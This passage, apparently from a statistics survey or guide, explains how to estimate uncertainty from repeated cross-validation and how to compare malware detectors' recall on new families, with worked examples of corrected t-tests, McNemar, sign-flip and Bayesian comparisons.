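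A small spread between repeated K-fold runs on the same data does not show that the estimate is precise. If a team runs five-fold cross-validation twenty times and the twenty averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, that figure measures only how much the result depends on how the files are assigned to folds. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that for well-behaved models this component becomes negligible relative to the total variance as the dataset grows.

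### No unbiased estimate from one run

One run of splits can't provide the unbiased estimate of τ that would make the standard error easy to correct. If μ is the true mean score, the square of a score averages σ² + μ², and the product of two different scores averages τ + μ². To estimate σ²/K + (K − 1)τ/K, we would have to weight the squares by 1/K and the products by (K − 1)/K. These weights add up to one, so the result also contains μ². Removing it requires an unbiased estimate of μ², which we could get by multiplying two independent scores, but a single run has no two independent scores.

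This argument covers only estimates made from squares and products of the split scores. In 2004, Bengio and Grandvalet proved more generally that, for K-fold cross-validation, no variance estimator computed from the held-out errors of one run is unbiased for every distribution of the data. A usable standard error therefore needs a further assumption, and the methods below differ mainly in which assumption they make.

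Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013) found an exception in *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators*. For learning methods with no random component, the variance of the average score over all possible splits with g training samples can be estimated without bias if the dataset has at least 2g + 2 samples. This condition makes sense given the algebra above, because 2g + 2 samples are just enough for two separate groups, each with g samples for training and one for testing. Scores from the two groups are independent, so their product is an unbiased estimate of the missing μ². With 1,000 files, however, the training set can have at most 499. The resulting standard error is valid for a detector trained on less than half the data, which may be noticeably worse than the one the team intends to use.

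### The corrected resampled t-test

The most common correction, from Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error*, multiplies the sample variance S² by a factor larger than 1/K.

Let ρ be the correlation between two split scores, so that τ = ρσ². The expected value of S² is then σ²(1 − ρ), and the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). Dividing the second by the first gives the factor that would make S² unbiased:

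1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)

The correlation is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio substitute a rough value for it. They pretend that a model's error on a test sample depends only on that sample and on the size of the training set, and not on which samples the training set contains. Two scores are then correlated only through the test samples they share. If v is the variance of a single result, a score based on n_test samples has variance v/n_test. Two random test sets from n samples share n_test²/n of them on average, which gives a covariance of v/n. The correlation is the ratio of the two:

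ρ = n_test/n = n_test/(n_test + n_train)

With this value, ρ/(1 − ρ) simplifies to n_test/n_train, and the corrected variance is

(1/K + n_test/n_train) × S²

The corrected resampled t-test divides the average score by the square root of this variance and compares the result with a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. To compare two detectors, an analyst uses the difference in their recall on each split as the score.

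For 80:20 splits, n_test/n_train is 1/4. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the two formulas give:

| Splits | Usual standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.53 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.50 |

An analyst who uses the middle column can make any nonzero difference significant by running more splits. With the correction, the standard error levels off at half the standard deviation of the scores.

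The substitute for ρ can be too high or too low. O'Connell and Speiser derive the condition under which the correction is right to a first approximation. The condition holds, for example, if the model trains by minimising the same smooth measure of error that the test reports, because small changes in the training data then have almost no effect on expected performance. Recall is not such a measure, so the correction is an approximation for it. A neural network usually minimises a loss based on its predicted probabilities, while recall counts how many scores exceed a threshold.

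Nadeau and Bengio tested the corrected resampled t-test on 20,000 images of letters. They drew 300 images at random, compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier that they had weakened to about the same accuracy, and repeated this 500 times. The tests were supposed to reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected resampled t-test did so far more often, and an ordinary t-test on a single split, which ignores variation in training, also rejected too often. The corrected test stayed close to 10%. Its power, or chance of detecting a real difference, barely improved beyond 15 splits.

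They also propose a more cautious method, the conservative Z. The analyst divides the data into two halves, runs the repeated splits separately on each, and takes half the squared difference between the two averages. The halves share no samples, so this is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a dataset half the size. That variance should be larger than the variance for the full dataset, which makes the test conservative. Repeating the division five to ten times makes the estimate stable but takes five to ten times as much computation.

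### Fifty splits and three splits

Suppose two detectors go through 50 random 90:10 splits, and an ordinary t-test on the differences in recall gives t = 4.42. The p-value is below 0.0001, which looks decisive. With n_test/n_train = 1/9, the corrected value is

t = 4.42 × √[(1/50) / (1/50 + 1/9)] = 1.73

and p rises to 0.091. Running more splits would not rescue the result. If the mean and standard deviation of the differences stayed the same, a thousand splits would raise the ordinary t to almost 20, while the corrected t could never exceed about 1.9.

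With three splits the correction matters less, because the estimate from the usual formula is already so uncertain. Suppose one detector beats another by 6, 1 and 5 points in three random 80:20 splits. The mean difference is 4 points and the deviations from it are 2, −3 and 1, so the sample variance is (4 + 9 + 1)/2 = 7.

| | Usual | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/4 |
| Standard error | 1.53 | 2.02 |
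| t | 2.62 | 1.98 |
| p | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 95% interval | −2.6 to 10.6 | −4.7 to 12.7 |

The interval includes a loss of almost 5 points, even though the detector scored higher on all three splits, by an average of 4 points. Most of the interval's width comes from having only two degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 4.30. With the same spread, the mean difference would have to be at least 8.7 points for the corrected test to reach significance. Using ten splits instead of three would help a great deal, mainly because it would give a more reliable estimate of how much the differences vary.

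### The 5×2 test and nested cross-validation

Another approach is the 5×2 test, which Dietterich proposed in 1998. The analyst splits the data in half at random, trains both classifiers on each half, and tests them on the other. This gives two differences in performance between the classifiers, from which the analyst computes a variance. After five such rounds, the analyst divides the first of the ten differences by the square root of the average of the five variances and compares the result with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

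Within each round of the 5×2 test, neither the training sets nor the test sets overlap, which reduces the correlation that makes the ordinary test unreliable. But the numerator uses only one of the ten differences, so it is noisy. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, the 5×2 test kept its false positive rate under control but had less power than the corrected resampled t-test, even when they withheld 40% of the data from the corrected test. The 5×2 test also uses only half the files for training, which is a disadvantage for families with few samples.

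People use the name nested cross-validation for two procedures. The more common one prevents bias from tuning. If a team chooses a detector's settings by their cross-validated recall and then reports the same recall, the figure will be too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Nested cross-validation instead tunes the settings by an inner cross-validation within each training set and uses the outer test set only for the final score. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, this takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 training runs. It removes the bias from tuning but does not by itself provide a standard error.

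Bates and colleagues designed the other procedure in 2024 to produce an interval. For each outer fold, it runs an inner cross-validation on the remaining data and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the outer fold. The average squared difference between the two, minus the part due to the fold's finite size, indicates how far off a cross-validation estimate tends to be. One repetition with ten folds takes 100 training runs, and the method needs many repetitions. The interval is for the performance of the model trained on the data at hand, whereas the corrected t-test is for the average performance of the models that the training procedure would produce.

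Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared thirteen ways of building such intervals, including the corrected t-test, the conservative Z and the method of Bates and colleagues. They used 19 tabular prediction problems and seven learning algorithms, and recorded coverage, width and running time. They released the methods that did well in the R package mlr3inferr. Simulations matter here because most of the intervals are heuristic adjustments of simpler ones, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found practical methods with proven long-run coverage only for a single split and for K-fold cross-validation.

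One of the proven intervals, from Bayle and colleagues in 2020, is the simplest and did very well in the comparison. It pools the held-out results from all K folds and divides their sample variance by the number of samples, so it is in effect the Wald interval for K-fold cross-validation. The interval is valid for the average performance of the K models from that run. O'Connell and Speiser show that it can be too narrow or too wide for the expected performance of the training procedure, because it leaves out variation from retraining. In one of their simulations, the omitted terms made up 45% of the main part of the variance.

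A smaller problem is that all the resampling methods train on only part of the data, so they tend to understate the performance of a final model trained on everything. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues saw this pessimistic bias in their results. If a detector's recall is still rising as its training set grows, a carefully computed interval from 50:50 splits can have the right width but be several points too low.

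### How many splits are worth running

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) recommends splitting repeatedly, well beyond the usual five splits. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) prove that a single pass of K-fold cross-validation is already optimal "at first order". Both papers are right because they measure different things.

O'Connell and Speiser separate the variance of a cross-validation estimate into two parts. Sampling variance comes from the draw of the dataset, and at a given training size it is the same for every splitting scheme. Split noise comes from the random assignment of samples to the training and test parts. Random splits have more of it because they test some files several times and others never, whereas K-fold cross-validation tests each file exactly once. If retraining has little effect on performance, their formulas give these variances for a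 test share of 20%:

| Scheme | Training runs | Variance relative to five-fold |
|---|---|---|
| One random split | 1 | 5 |
| Five random splits | 5 | 1.8 |
| Five-fold, one pass | 5 | 1 |
| Twenty random splits | 20 | 1.2 |
| Five-fold, four passes | 20 | 1 |

Five random splits take as much computation as one pass of five-fold cross-validation but have 80% more variance. Even twenty random splits have somewhat more variance than that single pass.

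Eve and colleagues express the benefit of more splits as a sample gain, which is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to match the precision of K splits. To measure each trained model's true performance, they used datasets large enough to set aside hundreds of thousands of samples. They subtracted each model's performance on these samples from its score on the small test set, leaving the error from having a finite test set. This subtraction removes differences in quality between the trained models, so the gain does not include the variation from retraining that O'Connell and Speiser's variance includes.

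In simulated data, Eve and colleagues found gains close to those in the table for two of their methods. With a test share of 20%, the predicted gain from K random splits is 5/(1 + 4/K), which is 4.2 for 20 splits and 4.9 for 200. They measured 4.1 at 20 splits and 4.8 at 200 for ridge regression, and 4.3 and 4.9 for a collection of randomised decision trees.

But a small neural network reached a gain of 10 after 200 splits, and a regression on randomly generated features reached 15. On real data, the gain was as high as 11 after only 20 splits. Testing every sample once can account for a gain of at most 5. The rest comes from models that make different mistakes each time they are trained. If a network misses a particular file in half its training runs, a single pass records a hit or a miss by chance, but the miss rate over twenty passes will be close to one half.

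An approximate formula from Eve and colleagues covers both cases:

gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

Here ω, which they call the redundancy, is the test share multiplied by the correlation between two models' errors on the samples both were tested on. If retrained models always miss the same files, that correlation is 1, ω is 0.2, and the gain cannot exceed 5. A gain of 15 after 200 splits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

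In O'Connell and Speiser's theory, these model-specific mistakes belong to the second-order terms. Their optimality result requires those terms to shrink faster than the rest of the variance as the dataset grows, which they do for many methods. With small datasets or unstable models, the terms can still matter. In their simulations, which used 250 to 1,000 samples, the first-order formula alone differed from the total variance by up to 23%, even with a smooth, stable model. They also prove that repeating K-fold cross-validation R times divides its remaining split noise by R.

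A team that can do only five training runs should use one pass of five-fold cross-validation instead of five random splits. For twenty runs, O'Connell and Speiser's results favour one pass with twenty folds over four passes with five, under conditions that they expect most learning methods to meet. The twenty-fold pass also trains each model on 95% of the data instead of 80%. To decide whether to do more runs, the team can check whether retrained models miss the same files. Eve and colleagues found that the redundancy after three random splits predicted the eventual gain fairly well, provided each test set had at least four or five samples.

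Retraining with new random seeds on one fixed split is a poor substitute for repeated splits. It averages out mistakes that depend on the seed, but every run uses the same test files, so the uncertainty from the choice of those files remains. If the learning method has no randomness, retraining produces the same classifier each time.

### The right order without significance

Eve and colleagues also compared three image classifiers that look for cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They first established which was really better from 50 experiments scored on about 245,000 reserved images. Then they checked how often a single experiment on a small dataset put two classifiers in the right order, and how often the corrected resampled t-test found the difference significant at the 5% level:

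| True order | Training images | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 above DenseNet121 | 400 | 46% | 70% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 above WideResNet101 | 240 | 62% | 96% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 above WideResNet101 | 400 | 72% | 100% | 10% |
| DenseNet121 above WideResNet101 | 640 | 76% | 100% | 32% |
| MobileNetV2 above WideResNet101 | 640 | 74% | 100% | 26% |

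Comparisons over 20 splits usually gave the right order, but the difference was rarely significant. Of the fourteen comparisons with a real difference, nine were not significant at 20 splits in any of the 50 experiments. Using more than about ten splits did not make the test more powerful, because its variance factor cannot fall below n_test/n_train.

The correction also seems too severe here. In the second row, 20 splits gave the right order 96% of the time. If the average differences were roughly normal, their mean was about 1.75 times their standard deviation, and a test with an accurate standard error would have detected the difference in well over a third of the experiments, but the corrected test detected it in none. When Eve and colleagues compared each classifier with itself, the test gave false positives in fewer than 3% of cases on average, which also suggests that it is cautious.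 A nonsignificant result from the corrected test is therefore weak evidence that two detectors are equally good.

Using more splits can also change which model ranks first, for reasons unrelated to test noise. On a task of predicting star ratings from reviews, the language model BERT had a slightly higher mean accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, but it ranked first in only 24% of experiments that used a single split. XLM-RoBERTa usually scored slightly higher but occasionally failed to train properly, and a single split seldom includes such a failure. With 20 splits, BERT ranked first 56% of the time. Anyone who can discard a failed run and train again may still prefer XLM-RoBERTa, so the individual scores are useful as well as their average.

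### What changes for recall

The formulas so far assume that every split tests the same number of samples. Recall is computed only on positives, and the number of positives in the test set can vary between random splits. If a detector catches 5 of 10 attacks in one split and 36 of 40 in another, the average of the two recalls is 70%, but the recall on the pooled attacks is 82%. The average weights the two splits equally, although the recall measured on ten attacks is much noisier. The derivation of the correction also assumes that all scores have the same variance σ², which is no longer true when the number of positives varies.

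The problem can be worse for a single family. If a family has ten files, a random 80:20 split leaves none of them in the test set about 11% of the time, and recall is then undefined. Stratifying by family puts exactly two of the files in each test set, but recall can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a t-test on a few such scores is of little use.

It is better to use K-fold cross-validation, count detections over all the folds, and divide by the size of the family. Each file is tested exactly once, so the denominator is always ten. A Wilson interval for the resulting recall accounts for the finite number of files, but not for the variation from retraining. O'Connell and Speiser do not treat recall separately, but their results for measures that average over samples should apply to recall if the folds contain equal numbers of positives, because recall is then an average of this kind over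 the positives.

After several passes, the analyst should first average the results for each file. If twenty passes over ten files give 200 results, 180 of them detections, a Wilson interval with n = 200 runs from 85% to 93%, while one with n = 10 runs from 60% to 98%. The n = 10 interval may be wider than necessary if the detector's misses vary from one training run to the next, but it represents the uncertainty much more accurately.

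### Family-disjoint splits

Nadeau and Bengio's correction assumes that the samples are independent and that it hardly matters which of them are in the training set. Neither is true when whole families move between the training and test sets. A detector's recall on a new family can depend heavily on whether its training data included a relative of that family. Two splits with similar training families will therefore have correlated scores even if they share no test families, and the correction does not account for this.

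The ratio n_test/n_train in the correction also needs rethinking, because the relevant overlap between splits is in families rather than files. Patel and colleagues put ten of their 184 families in each training set and ten others in each test set, so the ratio is 1, which would imply a correlation of one half between splits. But if the ten test families were drawn at random from the 184, two splits would share only about half a test family on average, and the correlation from shared test families would be 10/184, or about 5%. The ratio works only if each split uses all the data. Otherwise the correlation ρ should be the number of test families divided by the number in the whole collection, and even that leaves out the effect of shared training families.

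Unequal family sizes also make standard errors computed across folds unreliable. In *VOLTRON*, recall across the five family-disjoint folds has a standard deviation of 11.5 points, which gives a standard error of 5.1 points by the usual formula and 7.7 by the corrected one. Neither has a sound basis, because scores from folds with anywhere from one to 57 families do not come from the same distribution. The fold with a single family counts for a fifth of the average, and without it the average would rise from 85% to about 90%.

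Repeating a split cannot correct a flaw in how it divides the data. Baygin and colleagues point out that when medical recordings of the same people are in both the training and test parts, repetition only makes the estimate for known people more precise. Repeated random splits of malware likewise give a more precise estimate of recall for known families, but not for new ones.

A reasonable way to estimate recall on new families is to divide the families into folds, test on each fold once, and record one recall per family. The analyst can repeat this with different groupings to see how much a family's recall depends on which other families are in the training data. The analyst should then average the results for each family and compute the interval from those averages. Fifty regroupings of 20 families still produce only 20 averages, so the t multiplier has 19 degrees of freedom. Even this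 interval may be somewhat too narrow because the tests share training data.

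## Comparing two models on the same families

We can often show that one detector's recall on new families is five points higher than another's, even though the interval for each recall can easily be 40 points wide. A family that is hard for one detector is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when we subtract one recall from the other.

### From a higher score to a better model

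Suppose detector A catches 82% of the malware in a benchmark and detector B catches 74%. The conclusion that A is better depends on several further premises, and chance can mislead us about each of them:

1. A would also catch more of all the samples in these families, collected or not. The test contains only some of them, and those may happen to suit A.
2. A's training method would usually produce the better detector. A lucky random seed or training set can put the worse method ahead in a single run.
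3. A would also catch more samples from other families. The benchmark may happen to include two or three families that only A handles well.
4. A does not raise more false alarms. Each threshold depends on a finite set of benign files, so A may have ended up with a looser one.
5. The true difference is large enough to matter. A tiny true lead can look like a big one in a noisy test.

Few claims need all five, since the target of inference decides whether training methods and other families matter.

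The premise about other families is often the weakest for anyone who expects new malware. Patel and colleagues compared MalConv with an extended version, MalConvGCT. MalConvGCT was more accurate on ordinary splits, at 93.3% against 91.1%, but MalConv was ahead on family-disjoint splits at all three levels of difficulty, by 2.5, 2.3 and 11.2 points. Choosing between them by the ordinary result alone would therefore have meant picking the detector that did worse on new families.

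### Why pairing removes shared difficulty

If A and B stand for the two measured recalls, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance between the two detectors' recalls is zero if each detector is tested on its own random set of families. If both are tested on the same families, their recalls tend to rise and fall together with the difficulty of the set, so the covariance is usually positive and the difference between the recalls varies less.

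In the earlier invented test, recall had a standard deviation of 30 points across ten families. Suppose a second detector has the same spread, and the two detectors' recalls have a correlation of 0.95 across families. The difference on a single family then has a variance of 900 + 900 − 1,710 = 90 squared points, or a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The average difference over ten families has a standard error of 3.0 points. If each detector were tested on a separate set of ten families, the standard error would be 13.4 points.

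If A averages 78% recall and B averages 70%, their separate 95% intervals run from about 57% to 99% and from about 49% to 91%. These intervals share the range from 57% to 91%, yet the interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 14.8 points, which excludes zero. Overlapping intervals therefore do not show that two detectors have equal recall.

Overlapping 95% confidence intervals would not rule out a significant difference between the two models even if their recall estimates were independent. Two such intervals with equal standard errors overlap until the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.77 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which scores people and language models on the same 30 business projects, avoids the problem by computing intervals for the differences directly.

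A paired comparison can need far less data than an unpaired one. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that across 40 comparisons of language models, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing and by about 8 with it.

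Language models add noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that averaging many answers per question, together with pairing, reduces the 8 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps with a detector that samples text from a language model, but not with one that always gives a file the same score.

Pairing does not always reduce the variance. Akhi's prompt-injection detector missed most obfuscated attacks, which ProtectAI v2 caught, but did better than ProtectAI v2 on two of the other three types. Across the four attack types, their recalls have a correlation of about −0.7. The differences in recall have a standard deviation of 48 points, compared with 41 if we treated the recalls as uncorrelated. The larger figure is the right one because which detector is better depends heavily on the mix of attacks.

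### McNemar's test on samples

McNemar's test compares two finished detectors on the same malicious samples. Samples that both detectors caught, or both missed, provide no evidence about which is better. The test uses only b, the number that A alone caught, and c, the number that B alone caught. If the detectors have equal recall, each of these b + c samples is as likely to be in one group as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. For large counts,

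z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

The exact version uses the binomial distribution. Suppose A alone caught seven samples and B alone caught one. The probability of a split at least this uneven in A's favour is (1 + 8)/256, and doubling it to cover both directions gives p = 0.070. The normal approximation gives z = 2.12 and p = 0.034.

Neither version of the McNemar test is ideal for small test sets. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version rejects a true null hypothesis in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact version's rejection rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses some real differences it could detect. The normal version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland et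 al. recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In the example this gives 0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039. The mid-p test's rejection rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it had almost as much power as the normal version.

The two versions can also give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05 when the test set is large. In Kotawala's example, two language models differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the normal version gives p = 0.049 while the exact one gives p = 0.054. No important conclusion should depend on such a small difference in p-values.

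The test assumes that the samples are independent and that both models and their thresholds are fixed. Its p-value therefore accounts only for variation in which samples were drawn from these families, not for variation in training or in the choice of families.

### Three tests on families

For a claim about new families, the unit of analysis is the family. Each family contributes one number, model A's recall minus model B's, and the statistical tests use different methods to check whether those numbers are centred on zero.

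The paired bootstrap is the cluster bootstrap applied to these differences. Each resample draws whole families, with both detectors' results for each, and records the average difference in recall. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which compares forecasters of language-model training runs, resamples whole lineages of related models in the same way. As with a single detector, the families must be independent draws, and the intervals are too narrow when there are few families.

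The sign-flip permutation test starts from the idea that if the detectors are equally good, the labels A and B are interchangeable within each family. A difference of +5 points could then just as well have been −5:

1. List all 2^G ways to attach a plus or minus sign to the G differences.
2. Compute the average difference for each.
3. Take as the p-value the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

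This test does not require the differences to be normally distributed, but it does assume that the families are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, each difference has a distribution symmetric around zero. When applied to single samples instead of families, it is the same as the exact McNemar test.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size, with the smallest ranked 1, and adds up the ranks of the families where A did better. The p-value comes from comparing that sum with its distribution over all possible assignments of signs to the ranks. A family with a 40-point gap counts only slightly more than the family ranked just below it, even if that family has a 5-point gap. This limits the influence of a single outlying family, but the test can favor A even when A has the lower average recall, if A wins narrowly on most families and loses badly on one or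 two.

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) note in *Time for a Change* that the Wilcoxon test also assumes the differences come from a symmetric distribution, and is miscalibrated if they do not. The per-family differences in recall between models A and B may well be asymmetric, for example when A has learned to handle one kind of packed file that B always misses.

### A disagreement between samples and families

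Here is an invented test of six families with 100 samples each:

| Family | A caught | B caught | Only A | Only B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 90 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 78 | 80 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 3 | 95 | 92 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 4 | 62 | 66 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| 5 | 88 | 48 | 41 | 1 | +40 |
| 6 | 75 | 70 | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| All | 489 | 446 | 65 | 22 | +43 |

A's recall is 81.5% and B's is 74.3%. McNemar's test gives z = 43/√87 = 4.6, for a p-value of about 4 in a million.

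The sign-flip test gives a very different result, p = 0.41, because 26 of the 64 ways to assign signs produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed 7.2 points. The Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.44. A t interval for the average difference runs from −10 to 24 points.

Almost all of A's lead comes from family 5. On the 500 samples from the other five families, A caught only 3 more than B. McNemar's test treats the 41 files in family 5 that only A caught as 41 separate pieces of evidence. They are good evidence that A is better at detecting family 5, but they amount to only one observation about how A and B will compare on a seventh family. The other five families show no clear lead for either detector.

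Both results are correct, but they support different claims. A is better if these six families are all that matter. If they are a sample of many families, the test does not establish whether A is better on average. It is still worth investigating what A detects in family 5, since other families may share it.

Ignoring clustering can overstate the significance of a difference between two models on a real benchmark. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in a ranking based on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models in fifth and sixth place differed by 1.9 points, with a McNemar p-value of 0.00006. However, the differences clustered by subject, with a design effect of 6.7. Dividing z by the square root of 6.7 to account for this raises the p-value to about 0.12, although 14 subjects give only a rough estimate of the design effect.

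Accounting for groups does not always weaken a result. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares 66 pairs of models on questions about Indian financial regulations. The number of significant differences fell from 36 to 29 when the test accounted for which document each question came from. Nine pairs changed status, so eight must have lost significance and one must have gained it. A group-level test can be more sensitive when one model's lead is small but very even across groups.

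Analysts can compare several models at once by fitting a single regression with terms for the model, the question and the group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that paired tests are special cases of this approach, and that clustered tests are too under a further assumption.

### The smallest possible p-value

With few families, some tests cannot reach significance whatever the results. If A wins on all of G families, the only sign assignments as extreme as the observed one are all plus and all minus. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2^G:

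| Families, all won by A | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

The sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests share this floor. With five families, a 50-point lead on every family gives the same p-value as a 1-point lead. Six families are enough only if A wins them all, because even one narrow loss raises the p-value to at least 0.0625.

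*VOLTRON* had higher recall than MaMaDroid in all five of its folds, by 0.9 to 23.9 points and 11.3 on average. A two-sided sign-flip test with folds as the units gives a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five folds, so this value does not suggest that the detectors are equal. The folds contained 218 families, so a test on per-family differences could have given a much lower p-value.

A t-test has no such lower limit on p. If A leads by 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 points on five families, a t-test gives p of about 0.0001. The value is this small because the test assumes the differences are normally distributed, and under that assumption five leads so close together would be very unlikely if the true average were zero. Five families are too few to check the assumption, and a sixth on which A fails completely would overturn it.

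The paired bootstrap has no minimum p-value either, which is a defect here. If detector A has higher recall than detector B on every family, it also does in every resample, so the interval for the difference always excludes zero. When two detectors are equally good, all five differences will still have the same sign 6.25% of the time by chance. A bootstrap test at the 5% level therefore gives false positives at least 6.25% of the time with five families, and at least 25% of the time with three.

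Families that are too easy or too hard further reduce the number of useful comparisons. If both detectors catch everything in a family, or both miss everything, the difference in recall is zero whichever detector is better. A benchmark of twelve families may therefore contain only five on which the two detectors could differ. Patel and colleagues built their splits to have similar, chosen levels of difficulty partly for this reason.

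### Matched false positive rates

A detector can gain recall by flagging more files. While Patel and colleagues were training MalConvGCT, its recall jumped to 100% at two points because it was labelling every file as malware. A fair comparison fixes a false positive rate in advance, such as 1%, sets each detector's threshold so that it flags that share of a set of benign files, and then compares recall.

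The thresholds are themselves estimates. If the target rate is α and there are m benign files, the true false positive rate at the chosen threshold misses the target by a chance error with a standard deviation of about

√(α(1 − α)/m)

With 1,000 benign files and a target of 1%, this is 0.31 points, so the true rate could easily be 0.6% or 1.4%. The effect on recall depends on how steeply recall rises with the false positive rate:

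error in recall ≈ slope × error in false positive rate

Suppose recall rises by five points for each extra point of false positive rate near 1%. The threshold then adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.6 points to each detector's recall. If the two errors are independent, the error added to the difference in recall has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With 100,000 benign files, this would fall to 0.2 points.

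Testing on more malware does not reduce this error, because the same two thresholds apply to every family. If A's threshold is slightly too loose, A gains a little recall on most families at once, and readers of a test across families may mistake this for a real, consistent lead.

To account for uncertainty in the thresholds, the analyst can resample the benign files as well as the families in each round of the paired bootstrap, reset both thresholds to the target rate, and recompute the difference in recall. Both detectors should use the same benign files. If the detectors tend to give high scores to the same unusual programs, their threshold errors will partly cancel in the difference, as the effects of shared family difficulty do. If many benign files come from one software publisher, it is safer to resample whole publishers.

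If a company will ship two detectors with their thresholds already fixed, the recall comparison has no threshold error, and McNemar's test applies directly. The company then has to compare the false positive rates separately, with their own uncertainty.

### Valid intervals that fail for the difference

The simple interval that pools the held-out results of all cross-validation folds has proven coverage for one model if the learning method is stable enough. This guarantee may not extend to comparisons, because *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2026) proves that a comparison can be unstable even when both models are stable.

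One simulation study compared two fits of the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The two fits had almost the same penalty, √n and √n + 1, where n is the number of training samples. The simulated data had ten features, six of which had no effect, and n ranged from 90 to 90,000. At the largest n, the intervals for the error of a single fit had accurate coverage, but the intervals for the difference in error between the two fits missed the true difference far too often.

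The condition for a valid interval is that the ratio

r = n × γ / σ²

approaches zero as n grows. Here σ² is the variance of the expected loss from one test point to another, where loss is the squared error or, in a comparison, the difference between the two fits' squared errors. The term γ measures how much the loss on a test point changes when someone replaces a single training sample, after subtracting the change in average loss.

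For a single Lasso fit, σ² does not shrink towards zero as n grows, and r approaches zero. In the comparison, the two fits become nearly identical as n grows, so σ² falls in proportion to 1/n² or faster. But γ falls no faster than 1/(n²√n), so r grows at least as fast as √n. The remaining differences between the fits depend too much on the exact training data, and the interval does not account for this.

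Coefficients that are truly zero seem to cause the instability. In simulations where every feature had an effect, comparisons with soft-thresholding, a close relative of the Lasso, were stable. So were comparisons with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero.

It is uncertain how far this applies to malware detectors, because the proofs concern squared error in regression, not recall. Bayle and colleagues expect other algorithms to behave in the same way but make no claim about any. Two versions of one detector that differ only in a tuning setting would be the closest match, since they may also converge to nearly the same predictions. MalConv and XGBoost would probably still give different predictions on some files however much data they had, so the variance of their difference would not vanish. The problem does not arise when a study compares two trained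 detectors on a separate test set, because it does not retrain them.

Bayle and colleagues also describe a safer interval for the difference. The analyst computes a 97.5% interval for each model and subtracts the limits crosswise. If A's interval for recall is 78% to 86% and B's is 72% to 80%, the interval for the difference is −2 to 14 points. It has at least 95% coverage in large samples if each separate interval is valid. However, it is wider because it loses all the precision gained by pairing.

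### The probability of a difference that matters

None of these p-values is the probability that A is better, and with enough data even a tiny difference becomes significant. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) describes simulations with a trivial difference between two classifiers. With 50 datasets, the Wilcoxon test rejected the hypothesis of no difference about 25% of the time.

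Benavoli and colleagues argue that researchers should report Bayesian probabilities instead. They define a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, which they set at ±1 point for accuracy. They then calculate the probabilities that model A is better by more than 1 point, that model B is better by more than 1 point, and that the true difference lies inside the region.

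For repeated splits of one dataset, the Bayesian analysis uses a prior that favours no particular difference. The posterior distribution of the difference is then a Student t distribution with the same centre and standard error as in the corrected resampled t-test. In the earlier example, one detector led by 6, 1 and 5 points in three splits, with a corrected standard error of 2.02 and p = 0.19. For these results, the posterior gives an 86% probability that this detector is better by more than a point, a 7% probability that the two are practically equal (within a point of each other), and a 7% probability that it is worse by more than a point.

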